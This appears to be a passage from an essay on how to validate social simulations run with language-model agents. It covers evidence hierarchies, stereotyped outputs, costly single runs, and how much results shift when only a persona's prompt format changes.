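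Vezhnevets and colleagues propose judging such simulations by a ranking of evidence borrowed from medicine. Evidence from real life is at the top, followed by controlled experiments, observational data and, at the bottom, consistency with earlier theory. If a simulation predicted that a rent subsidy would halve petty fraud, the best evidence would come from a town that introduced the subsidy after the researchers had published their prediction. A laboratory game in which people can lie to cover a debt would be weaker evidence, court records weaker still, and agreement with a theory that poverty causes theft the weakest.

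The lowest level of evidence is especially weak for language models because their training data probably includes the theory. A model trained on many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma may reproduce their findings without simulating anyone's decision. It may also reproduce stereotypes of poor people instead of their experience, and a reader who shares those stereotypes will find the result realistic.

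Few studies validate their simulations thoroughly. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 simulations with language-model agents and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether people or other models found the agents believable. Most simulations were run only once, partly because of cost. They estimated that a simple simulation of 100 agents cost about $5 per run with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025 and $100 with a better one, so 1,000 runs would have cost $5,000 or $100,000.

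Skipping the repeats is risky because details that seem trivial can determine the result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which the researchers changed only the layout of a persona, using formats such as prose, a bullet list and a table. This shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point.

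The usual reply is that simulations can be useful without predicting anything. Larooij and Törnberg think they may work best in the early stages of theorising, as a quick way to try out ideas. Vezhnevets and colleagues accept a lower standard of evidence when the purpose is to decide what to study next. Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University told Live Science that she sees Emergence World as a way to stress-test possibilities, not as a forecast.

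This reply is convincing as long as researchers go on to test the hypotheses. If Ruth's frauds nearly always follow a rejected request for help, that suggests an interesting idea about debt and dishonesty, which a laboratory experiment with people could check. Ye and colleagues would still ask for some evidence that the pattern isn't an accident of one prompt, one run or one model. That seems right, because running the town again with a second model is much cheaper than recruiting 200 people to study a pattern that may be an accident.
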